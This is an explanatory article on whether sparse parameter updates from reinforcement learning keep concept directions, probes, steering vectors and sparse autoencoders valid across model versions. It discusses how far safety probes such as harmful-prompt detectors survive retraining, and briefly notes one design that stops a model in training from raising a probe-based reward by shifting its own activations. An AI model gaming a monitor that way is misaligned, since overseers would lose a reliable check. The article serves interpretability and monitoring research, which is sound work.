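# Do sparse parameter updates from reinforcement learning keep a model's concept directions stable?

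## Weights, activations and concept directions

Large language models are neural networks that predict text, and developers build them in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model. Shorter rounds of training then turn the base model into an assistant, or make it better at mathematics and programming. In one kind of later training, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a procedure scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning often changes only a minority of the numbers that make up a model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites a finding that it changes about 5% to 30% of them.

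Researchers have developed tools for examining and changing a model's internal state. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from that state, such as whether a request is harmful. A steering vector is added to the internal state to push the model's behaviour one way or another. A sparse autoencoder breaks the state into a few components that people can often interpret. Researchers build each of these tools on one version of a model, and developers keep replacing the versions. To rebuild a probe, researchers have to collect labelled prompts again, run them through the new model and refit the classifier, while a sparse autoencoder needs activations from a large body of text. Researchers could avoid this work if the old tools still worked on a model whose weights have mostly not changed.

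### Parameters and activations

A parameter, or weight, is a number learned in training that stays fixed while people use the model. An activation is a number the model computes from its parameters and a particular input, so activations change with the prompt. Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all work on activations, whereas the sparse updates from reinforcement learning are changes to parameters. Most of the difficulty is in working out how those updates affect activations.

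Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of *d* numbers, for each one. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, *d* is 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the account that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave, each layer "reads" from a running vector by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and "writes" by adding its result back to the same vector. That running vector is the residual stream. Leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vector, one layer does this to the stream *h*:

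$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The attention block, Attn, brings in information from earlier tokens. Its weight matrices determine how much each earlier position contributes to the current one, and what information it contributes. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

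$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here the *W*s and *b*s are parameters, and *h* and everything that comes out of the formula are activations.

Each block only adds to the residual stream, so the stream's value at any depth is the original token vector plus everything earlier blocks have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Changing a weight in layer 3 therefore changes what layer 3 adds, and every later layer starts from a slightly different vector.

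Elhage and colleagues also conclude from this structure that the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. If one rotated the whole stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the activations would all be different but the model would behave exactly as before.

### How later training changes the weights

The parent model is the exact checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) that a training run starts from. It may be a pretrained base model or one that has already been tuned several times.

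Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example answers for the model to imitate. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), SFT uses the same loss function as pretraining, so training adjusts the weights to make each next token of the example more probable. However, the loss leaves out the prompt, so the model learns only to produce the response.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a fixed program checks whether the model's answer is correct, for instance by comparing it with a known result. The program gives a set reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise, so the model needs no example answers to imitate. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, introduced the name.

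The reward still has to become a change in the weights, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common way of doing that. For each question the training program samples a group of answers from the current model and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

The original version took its rewards from a learned scoring model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the form that RLVR uses, where *R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage *A* of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers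 more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

GRPO also discourages large changes in the model's output probabilities in two ways. It clips the objective, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability too far in a single step, and it penalises the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. Neither method directly constrains the weights or activations.

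Subtracting the parent model's weights from the trained model's weights gives the update, whose sparsity, size and rank are easy to confuse. Sparsity is the share of stored parameters that are the same before and after training. Models often store weights in low-precision formats that can round a tiny change away, which increases this share. Size is the norm of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Ten weights that each move by 1 give an update of the same size as a million weights that each move by about 0.003. An update to a weight matrix is full-rank if no smaller subspace of the matrix's inputs and outputs contains it. A very sparse update can still be full-rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix alters about 0.02% of the entries but can change the output for every nonzero input.

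### Concept directions and the tools that use them

XSTest is a collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that deliberately uses the same alarming words in both groups, such as the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" and the unsafe prompt "How can I kill a person?" If we run all 450 prompts through a model and record the residual stream at one layer, each prompt becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the unsafe prompts lie mostly to one side of the safe ones, the vector pointing from one group to the other is a concept direction.

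The simplest way to find it is to subtract one group's average from the other's:

$$d = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x)$$

Here *A* is the set of examples with the property, *B* the set without it, and *h(x)* the activation for input *x*. Researchers usually rescale *d* to length one, since only its direction matters.

A logistic-regression probe finds a concept direction *w* by optimisation. It gives each input a score *s(x)* = *w* · *h(x)* + *b* and turns the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e<sup>−s</sup>). The fitting procedure picks *w* and *b* so that the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. The score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along *w*, so moving the activation any distance at right angles to *w* doesn't change the score.

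The two methods can give different directions for the same concept. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, used both to separate reasoning problems from factual-recall questions in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. Each method separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the cosine between the two directions (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) averaged only about 0.85 across layers and dropped to around 0.75 in the middle of the network. Both directions came from the same model, with no training in between. When the groups are far apart, many vectors separate them equally well, so the concept direction depends partly on the method used to find it.

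The usual metric for a probe is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the alarm threshold is set correctly.

Researchers can also use *d* as a steering vector, adding a multiple of it to the residual stream to change the model's behavior as it generates text. Measuring and steering both assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction, so that projecting activations onto the direction measures the concept and adding the direction strengthens it. Barez and colleagues treat this hypothesis as an approximation that works for some concepts and fails for others. They also warn that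 finding a direction that steers a concept such as refusal doesn't show that the model has no other representation of it.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without labels. An encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, most of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions:

$$h \approx \sum_i z_i f_i$$

Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the entries in *z*. Each *f* is a feature, which ideally fires for something a person can name. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs as separate modules that researchers attach to a frozen model. An SAE's thousands of directions, and the encoder weights and offsets that determine when each feature fires, are therefore all fitted to the activations of one fixed set of weights.

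### Drift, stability, decodability and transfer

Now take a parent model and the same model after reinforcement learning. "Did the representation survive?" could mean at least four things.

| Quantity | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Activation drift | Run the same inputs through both models; take 1 minus the average cosine between matching activations |
| Direction stability | Fit the concept direction separately on each model; take the cosine between the two |
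| Decodability | Fit a new probe on the trained model; measure its AUC there |
| Probe transfer | Take the parent's probe, unchanged; measure its AUC on the trained model |

Suppose the activation space has only two dimensions, so each prompt is a point on a plane. In the parent model, the safe and unsafe prompts form tight, round clusters centered at (−1, 20) and (1, 20), respectively. The concept direction then points to the right, and the probe's boundary is the vertical line x = 0.

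Suppose training rotates the two clusters by 90 degrees around their midpoint, to (0, 19) and (0, 21). Every dot is still almost straight up from the origin and about 20 units away, so drift is only about 0.001. But the concept direction has also turned by 90 degrees, so direction stability is zero. A new probe with a horizontal boundary separates the clusters perfectly, while the old probe does no better than chance.

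Training could instead move both clusters straight down to (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Drift would then be large, about 0.95, but the concept direction would stay the same and the old probe would work as well as before.

If the clusters turn by only 30 degrees, the distance between them along the old probe's direction falls to about 87% of its original value (the cosine of 30 degrees), which barely lowers AUC when the clusters are tight. If both clusters shift five units to the right, the direction stays the same and AUC stays perfect, but every safe prompt is now on the unsafe side of the old boundary and sets off a false alarm. If the clusters keep their centres but spread out until they overlap, the direction is stable, but every probe gets worse, whether old or new.

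The number 20 in the picture is more realistic than it looks, because residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values. Tsatsos found that these coordinates dominate the cosine between raw vectors. For one pair of models, the raw cosine between safety directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out. Tsatsos therefore divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before comparing directions. Cosines reported in different papers may not be comparable, since they may measure rather different things.

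In real models too, a concept's direction can change while probes still detect the concept. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public GRPO-trained version of it and found an average direction stability of about 0.45, yet new probes still reached an AUC of 1.00. Nabi tested each probe only on its own model, so the comparison did not measure whether probes transfer between the two. Tsatsos measured transfer, but on models made by distillation (imitating a stronger model's answers) or instruction tuning rather than by reinforcement learning alone. The safety direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the old probe's AUC on XSTest changed by less than 0.03.

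### The chain from few changed weights to a working tool

The argument for keeping old tools is that few weights changed, so the function the model computes changed little, so its activations moved little, so the concept direction stayed where it was and the old tool still works. Tsatsos calls the later part of this chain the "preserved-representation assumption", meaning that the new model keeps the old representation closely enough for an old linear classifier to still separate the classes.

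Each step can fail separately. The step from few weights to a similar function can fail because the function depends on which weights changed and by how much, not just on how many changed. The step from function to activations fails for the rotated model that Elhage and colleagues describe, which behaves identically with completely different activations. This is an extreme case that a sparse update could hardly produce, since rotating the stream would alter nearly every weight. The quarter turn on the graph paper breaks the step from activations to direction, and the slide to the right breaks the step from direction to tool, at least for a probe with a fixed threshold.

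A probe can still work after the activations have moved a long way. When both clusters moved straight down, the old probe's output didn't change, because the movement was at right angles to its weight vector. So the size of the measured drift is only weak evidence of whether a probe still works.

A probe only has to separate two groups of activations, but a steering vector has to change what the model does, which depends on how the later layers respond to it. Nabi points out that a direction can remain unchanged and be causally irrelevant. The parent's direction could therefore pass all four tests in the table and still fail to steer the trained model.

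## The case that sparse updates leave concept directions in place

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public models before and after reinforcement learning and counted the weights that had stayed the same. They defined update sparsity as

$$\mathrm{sparsity}(\theta^0, \theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\lVert \theta^1 - \theta^0 \rVert_0}{n}$$

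where θ⁰ and θ¹ are the weights before and after training, *n* is the number of weights, and the double bars with a subscript 0 count the entries that aren't zero. In practice they treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 10⁻⁵, to allow for the limited precision of bfloat16, the 16-bit number format that all the models use.

By this count, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same in ten released models. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one of the ten, 86.0% of the weights didn't change after about 8,000 steps of GRPO training directly from a pretrained base model. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

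Mukherjee and colleagues use "reinforcement learning" broadly. GRPO, PPO and PRIME sample answers from the model during training and score them. DPO, KTO and ORPO instead learn from stored answers that someone has marked as better or worse, and the model generates nothing while it trains. The paper's appendix also repeats the count with stricter tolerances, and for some models the choice matters a great deal:

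| Trained model | Method | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Mistral-ORPO-alpha | ORPO | 53.2% | 50.4% |

The last model appears only in the appendix and falls well below the 68.5% that the main text gives as the minimum. Still, even the lowest figure here is more than three times the highest one for supervised fine-tuning, so the contrast between the two kinds of training doesn't depend on the tolerance. (Whether bfloat16 rounding hides many small changes is a separate question.)

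### Where the changes are

In the DPO and PRIME models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed entries. The normalisation layers were the exception and hardly changed. By contrast, *Sparsity Curse* (2026), a study of merging models trained with RLVR, reports that most updates were in the middle layers.

The updates were also nearly full-rank. In the four models that Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the average rank across each model's matrices was 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum. This rules out one simple argument for stability, that training happens in a small subspace and leaves concept directions outside it unchanged.

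However, rank counts every direction equally, whether the update along it is tiny or large. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and a teacher model gives feedback on every token. The updates were again numerically full-rank. Yu and colleagues split them into singular components, which are pairs of input and output directions ordered by strength. When they kept only the strongest 1% of components and rescaled them to the original update's size, the model kept all of its gains in reasoning. The same operation failed for a model trained by supervised fine-tuning. A defender of stability can therefore still argue that most of training's effect on the model comes from changes along relatively few directions.

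### Training only the weights that changed

A weight might end up unchanged because the model never needed to change it, or because training moved it and later moved it back. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the unchanged weights contributed to training. They trained a model normally, then trained the same parent model again with the same data and settings, freezing the weights that were unchanged at the end of the first run.

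The second model did as well as the first or slightly better. With DPO, it averaged 41.9 over five tests, against 40.3 for ordinary training. With PRIME, it scored 72.2 on a set of 500 mathematics problems, against 69.8. Most of the weights also matched, 94.0% in the DPO pair and 90.5% in the PRIME pair, and all of them matched at a looser tolerance of 10⁻⁴.

The match in weights is weaker evidence than it seems. The frozen weights match almost automatically, because the first run left them unchanged. In a PRIME run that Mukherjee and colleagues analysed, about 80% of the weights ended up unchanged. If the share was similar here, only about half of the weights that the second run could change ended within 10⁻⁵ of their values in the first. The looser tolerance of 10⁻⁴ is also easy to meet. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, and with the usual Adam optimizer each step moves a weight by roughly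 the learning rate at most, so a weight needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move by 10⁻⁴. The test scores are better evidence, since they show that the model can learn the task without changing the frozen weights.

Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment for on-policy distillation and added a comparison with random subsets of the same size. On two sets of competition problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35.5% with ordinary training, 35.1% when training could change only the weights that the first run had changed, and 32.9% with a random subset. The choice of weights therefore had a modest effect.

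Different runs from the same parent also tend to change the same weights. If *I*₁ and *I*₂ are the sets of weights that two runs changed, the overlap from the first run's side is

$$o_1 = \frac{|I_1 \cap I_2|}{|I_1|}$$

Mukherjee and colleagues compared pairs of training runs by measuring the share of one run's changed weights that the other run also changed. If the two sets of changed weights were independent, this overlap would equal the share of all weights that the other run changed. Two DPO runs with different random seeds overlapped by about 60%, against 36.7% by chance. With different training data, the overlap was 26.7% measured from one run and 67.1% from the other, against 14.6% and 36.7% by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, the overlaps were 59.1% and 33.2%, against 23.0% and 12.9% by chance.

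The overlap gives some reason to hope that a probe that survives one reinforcement learning run will probably survive the next run from the same parent. But two runs can change the same weights in different ways. *Sparsity Curse* compared two models after reinforcement learning and found that their updates at the same layer were nearly at right angles.

### Training on what the model already writes

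GRPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model has little effect on the sparsity. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the usual restraints, including this penalty, and 68.8% stayed the same without them. A preceding round of supervised fine-tuning isn't necessary either, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero had none and its updates were still sparse.

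They attribute the sparsity to training on text close to what the model would already write. To test this, they compared supervised fine-tuning on the model's own text with DPO on unfamiliar text. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was fine-tuned on its own answers, keeping only those that passed a filter, 91.2% of the weights didn't change. A version that repeats the sampling and filtering over several rounds left 69.4% unchanged. DPO normally follows supervised fine-tuning on similar data, which makes the text familiar to the model. Without that earlier step, DPO left only about 7% of the weights unchanged, much like ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

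So sparsity seems to depend more on the data than on whether the training counts as reinforcement learning. For anyone who wants to reuse a probe, knowing where the training text came from is more useful than knowing the name of the algorithm.

We can see why familiar text asks for less change by looking at a single token. Before a model outputs probabilities, it gives each possible next token a raw score *z*. If *p* is the resulting list of probabilities and *e*<sub>y</sub> is a list with a 1 for the token *y* that actually comes next and 0 everywhere else, then

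$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial z} = e_y - p$$

Training pushes up the score of token *y* with a strength of one minus the probability the model gave it, so the strength is 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.99 for a probability of 0.01. When the model samples *y* itself, it picks each token as often as its probability *p* implies, so the pushes average to zero unless different answers receive different rewards.

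Small gradients don't guarantee small updates, because Adam rescales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. The total change also depends on whether successive steps point in the same direction. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine between each new gradient and the running average of earlier ones. It was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning, where the steps must have partly cancelled out. When plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale steps, replaced Adam, reinforcement learning changed only 0.02% to 0.46% of the weights and the models did about as well.

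On-policy distillation is a good independent check on this explanation, because the model trains on its own text but gets detailed feedback on every token instead of a single reward. If the sparsity came from having so little feedback, it should disappear under distillation. Yu and colleagues found that it persisted, with 64% to 83% of the weights unchanged across seven pairs of models. In the closest comparison, where both methods started from the same parent model, on-policy distillation left 83.0% of the weights unchanged and supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers left 26.6%.

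One exception in the same study is JustRL, a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own answers, which kept only 34.7% of its parent's weights unchanged. Training on familiar text evidently doesn't guarantee a sparse update. Mukherjee and colleagues also relied partly on public checkpoints that differ in other ways, and they acknowledge that several causes may interact.

Sparsity also falls as training goes on. In the PRIME run, it declined gradually and levelled off at around 80%. By the end, about 72% of the weights had never changed, and another 8% had changed and then returned to their starting values. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's sparsity was 86.0% after more than 20 times as many steps, which Mukherjee and colleagues take as a sign that the decline mostly happens early. That compares two different models, though, so it's weaker evidence than a single very long run would be.

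### From sparse updates to stable directions

To argue from sparse weight updates to stable activations, we also need to know how large the updates are. Yu and colleagues measured both sparsity and size. In DeepScaleR, a small model trained with RLVR, 77.9% of the weights were unchanged, and the norm of the whole update was 0.07% of the norm of the parent's weights. For supervised fine-tuning from the same parent, the update's relative norm was 0.83%, more than ten times as large.

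Suppose a matrix *W* becomes *W* + Δ*W*. If the inputs point in no particular direction, the typical change in the output, relative to the output itself, is

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F}{\lVert W \rVert_F}$$

where the subscript *F* marks the same norm as above. An update of 0.07% would then change each matrix's output by about 0.07%. Real inputs do have preferred directions, so this is a rough guess rather than a bound, but it gives a sense of the scale.

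The concept direction has some further protection because it is a difference between two averages. If δ(*x*) is how far training moves the activation for input *x*, the new direction is

$$d' = d + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A}\delta(x) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\delta(x)$$

Any movement that the two groups share drops out, so to turn the direction, training has to move unsafe prompts differently from safe ones.

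In the earlier example, the two clusters were 2 units apart and about 20 units from the origin. If each moves by 0.07% of its distance from the origin, and they move in opposite directions at right angles to the line between them, the concept direction turns by less than one degree. If the changes build up through the layers until each cluster moves by 1%, the direction turns by about 11 degrees, and the old probe would still capture 98% of the separation between the groups.

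The argument is strongest for concepts that have little to do with the training task. RLVR usually uses mathematics and programming problems, which don't obviously train the model to treat harmful requests differently from harmless ones. The argument is weaker for a direction that separates reasoning from recall, because RLVR rewards better reasoning.

Training also doesn't seem to work mainly by rewriting the strongest structure in each weight matrix. In an experiment in *The Path Not Taken* (2025), reinforcement learning made the least progress when it could change only the half of the weights most important to that structure. Yu and colleagues likewise found that on-policy distillation barely altered the singular values of the parent model's matrices. If the main concepts from pretraining are stored in this structure, later training would mostly leave them alone, but neither study tested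 where particular concepts are stored.

Some evidence also comes from inside the models. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) used a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary that researchers fit to several models at once to see which features the models share. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features specific to the fine-tuned model, while reinforcement learning mostly kept the shared features and changed how strongly they were active.

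Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked instead at circuits, meaning the attention heads (parallel units within an attention block) that a model relies on for a task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and found that the model kept 72.5% of its original circuit after reinforcement learning and 59.0% after supervised fine-tuning. But the circuits contain around half of the model's heads, so random sets of the same size would have shared about 51% and 46% of the original, respectively. Reinforcement learning still has an advantage in this experiment after allowing for chance overlap, but it changed the circuit considerably. Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't attribute the advantage to sparsity.

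### Who relies on stability

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest only that reinforcement learning may preserve a model's earlier abilities better than supervised fine-tuning because it changes fewer weights. They didn't test probes, steering vectors or any other tool that reads activations.

Tsatsos comes closest to connecting the two. He found that some reinforcement learning checkpoints had almost the same activations as their parents, and noted that this agrees with the sparsity result. But he left those checkpoints out of the study because they had changed too little to really test a probe. Other researchers do keep using a tool from the parent model through reinforcement learning, and they give different reasons for it.

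The most direct example is DiRL, a training method from Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Before training, they compute a concept direction *k* as the difference in average final-layer activations between prompts that call for reasoning and prompts that call for recall. They keep *k* fixed throughout training.

During training, DiRL projects the average activation of each answer onto *k*. Answers with a positive projection go in the reasoning group, and the rest go in the memorisation group. DiRL then estimates how each answer would change the model's weights and compares this with the changes that answers in the reasoning group would cause. Unusual answers earn a bonus if they are in the reasoning group and a penalty if they aren't. Qwen3-4B-Base trained with DiRL solved 83.0% of a set of mathematics problems on the first try, compared with 77.4% when trained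 with ordinary GRPO.

DiRL depends heavily on *k* keeping its meaning. If the direction turned far enough, DiRL would start rewarding the wrong answers. Xia and colleagues justify keeping *k* fixed by citing GRPO's penalty on changes in output probabilities, which they expect to preserve the overall geometry of the residual stream. They don't cite sparsity, which is a separate reason, since Mukherjee and colleagues found almost the same sparsity without the penalty.

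Xia and colleagues checked the assumption by recomputing the direction during training. It had turned by only 5.75 degrees in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 4.86 degrees in a 4-billion-parameter one. In the smaller model, the original direction classified prompts with accuracy 0.926 before training and 0.924 after. This is good evidence for those runs, but the result may not hold for other runs. The checkpoints appear to come from DiRL itself, whose reward depends on *k* and might help hold it in place. Nabi, responding to this method, found a much larger turn in a different model trained with GRPO.

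Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, rely on a whole dictionary of directions. They train a sparse autoencoder on the parent model, freeze it, and use its features throughout reinforcement learning to decide which tokens in an answer deserve credit. A token gets more credit if similar tokens appear mainly in correct answers. To support reusing the frozen features, they ran the same text through a 1.7-billion-parameter model before and after training, and found that 94.3% to 97.1% of the 1,000 most frequently active features were still among the top 1,000. Most of the common features therefore stayed common, though they could have been firing on different tokens.

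Researchers can also avoid assuming that concept directions stay in place. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write useful practice problems, with a probe providing the reward. The system runs each new problem through a frozen copy of the parent model, and the probe scores the copy's activations. The probe is therefore always applied to the model it was built for, and the model in training can't raise its reward by shifting its own activations. This requires an extra pass through a second model for every problem, and it only works for judging finished text. It can't detect what the newly trained model represents internally, which is usually the purpose of a safety monitor.

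## The case that sparsity alone says nothing about directions

Even if all of these measurements are correct, they may not justify reusing a probe. Sparsity measures how many weights change, but whether a concept direction rotates depends on how those changes affect the activations that carry the concept. Small examples from linear algebra are enough to show this.

A weight matrix *W* turns an incoming activation *h* into *Wh*. Training replaces *W* with *W* + Δ*W*, which changes the output by Δ*W h*. Three properties depend only on Δ*W*: its number of nonzero entries, its size (the norm), and its rank, which is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A fourth property, alignment, also depends on the concept. It is how Δ*W* acts on the difference in activations between examples with the concept and examples without it.

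### Four updates of the same size

Let *W* be the 1,000-by-1,000 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and let the incoming concept direction be (1, 0, 0, …). Each update in the table has a norm of about 0.316, which is 1% of the norm of *W*.

| Update | Entries changed | Rank | Turn of the concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.01 to every diagonal entry | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0° |
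| Add 0.01 to every entry in the first column | 0.1% | 1 | 17.4° |
| Add 0.316 to one off-diagonal entry in the first column | 0.0001% | 1 | 17.5° |
| Add or subtract 0.000316, at random, everywhere except the first column | 99.9% | 999 | 0° |

Two updates to the 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix can each add 0.01 to 1,000 entries and affect directions differently. Adding 0.01 along the diagonal makes every vector 1% longer without turning it. Adding 0.01 down the first column sends (1, 0, 0, …) to (1.01, 0.01, 0.01, …), a turn of 17.4 degrees, because the 999 small numbers have a combined length of 0.316. The single-entry update turns this vector just as far with a thousandth as many changes. The dense update doesn't turn it, because the output for (1, 0, 0, …) depends only on the matrix's first column.

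The diagonal example depends on *W* being the identity. If *W* already turned its input by 90 degrees, adding 0.01 along the diagonal would turn the output by about half a degree. The single-entry change turns the first coordinate direction by 17.5 degrees but doesn't affect the input (0, 1, 0, …), so one update can break a probe for one concept without affecting a probe for another.

Knowing the size of the update as well as the count wouldn't be enough, since all four updates are the same size. *GRRR* (2026) compares the weight updates from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and states, "Magnitude does not determine direction."

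The arrangement of the changed entries also matters. *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* (Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2009) studies how to split a matrix into a sparse part and a low-rank part. It notes that the split can be ambiguous, since a matrix with a single nonzero entry is both sparse and rank one. It also shows that a matrix with only a few nonzero entries in each row and column can't have very large singular values for the size of its entries, while a matrix with the same number of nonzero entries all in one column can.

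The largest singular value is the spectral norm, which Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, define as the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector:

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_{2} = \max_{h \neq 0} \frac{\lVert \Delta W\,h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The norm is 0.01 for the diagonal update and 0.316 for the column. *Toward a First-Principles Update Geometry for the Language-Model Head* (2026) shows that if the inputs have length at most *H*, the largest possible change in the output is exactly *H* times this norm.

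This weakens the earlier estimate that an update of 0.07% changes a matrix's output by about 0.07%. That estimate assumed inputs with no preferred direction. In a 1,000-wide matrix that scales all directions equally, an update of the same size could change the output for one particular input by as much as 0.07% × √1,000, or 2.2%. Reaching that maximum would require the whole update to lie in one singular component and the input to line up with it.

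Real updates can come fairly close to the first condition. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing language model, found that the largest change from reinforcement learning had 89% of its squared size in one singular component. But it also found that the model's internal representations of its reasoning steps didn't change further during that training. So even a highly concentrated update can leave the representation of interest unchanged.

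### The count depends on the coordinates

The count of changed parameters also can't determine what happens to a direction for a more general reason. Elhage and colleagues describe how a model can be rotated into an equivalent one. If *Q* is the rotation, a matrix *W* that reads from the residual stream and writes back to it becomes *QWQ*ᵀ, and its update Δ*W* becomes *Q*Δ*WQ*ᵀ. The size and rank of the update stay the same, as does the angle between any two directions if we rotate both.

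The number of changed entries depends on the coordinates used. In the table's example with a single changed entry, a random rotation of the coordinates leaves *W* as the identity, and the concept direction still turns by 17.5 degrees. But nearly all of the million entries in the update are now nonzero, with a typical size of about 0.0003, so the same change to the function goes from 0.0001% dense to nearly 100% dense.

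The coordinates do matter to the training program, because Adam rescales the step for each weight separately. *The Path Not Taken* reports an experiment in which researchers rotated or reordered parts of two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computed. After reinforcement learning, the weights that had changed in those layers overlapped with those changed in an ordinary run only about as much as expected by chance. The overlap stayed high in the layers they had left alone. Sparsity can therefore help explain how training works on a particular set of stored weights, but it doesn't determine any angle between concept directions.

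### What full rank rules out

Mukherjee and colleagues measured updates of nearly full rank, which contradicts the claim that training stays in a small subspace. Some readers go further and take this as evidence that concept directions must move. If Δ*W* is a square matrix of exactly full rank, Δ*W h* is nonzero for every nonzero input *h*, so the update changes the matrix's output for every such input.

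But an output can change without turning, as it does with the diagonal update, and the change can also be tiny.

An update of nearly full rank can still leave a concept direction unchanged. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, an update with 99.4% of the maximum rank has no effect on a subspace of about 25 dimensions, and a concept direction takes up only one. The earlier dense update left out a whole column, but even an update that changes every entry can leave a direction unchanged. Suppose the concept direction is spread evenly over all 1,000 coordinates, (1, 1, 1, …), and each row of Δ*W* contains 500 entries of 0.01 and 500 of −0.01 in random order. Each row sums to zero, so Δ*W* sends (1, 1, 1, …) to zero and the concept direction stays exactly where it was. Yet the update has a norm of 10, almost a third of the norm of the identity matrix, and its rank is almost certainly 999.

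We should also expect scattered changes to have high rank. Adding random numbers to a randomly chosen 20% of a large matrix's entries will almost certainly produce an update of full rank. We can therefore infer very little about any particular concept from the measurements.

### How a concept direction moves

What does turn a concept direction is a difference in how the positive examples *A* and the negative examples *B* move. With δ(*x*) again standing for the movement of the activation for input *x*, the direction changes by

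$$d' - d = \bar{\delta}_A - \bar{\delta}_B$$

where the bars stand for averages, and any shift common to all inputs cancels, however large it is.

For one matrix whose inputs haven't changed, δ(*x*) is Δ*W h*(*x*), and the identity becomes

$$d' - d = \Delta W\,(\bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B)$$

Here the *h*s are the activations going into the matrix. The update acts only on the incoming concept difference, which gives alignment a precise meaning. The direction stays the same if Δ*W* maps this difference to zero or only stretches the outgoing *d*, and it turns if Δ*W* adds a component perpendicular to *d*.

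A shift in activations that is the same for all inputs can have a large effect on behaviour. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, studied models that generate images and video. They froze each original model and added the same set of vectors to its activations for every prompt. They fitted the vectors to imitate the output of a version trained with reinforcement learning. In six image models, the vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement in reward from reinforcement learning.

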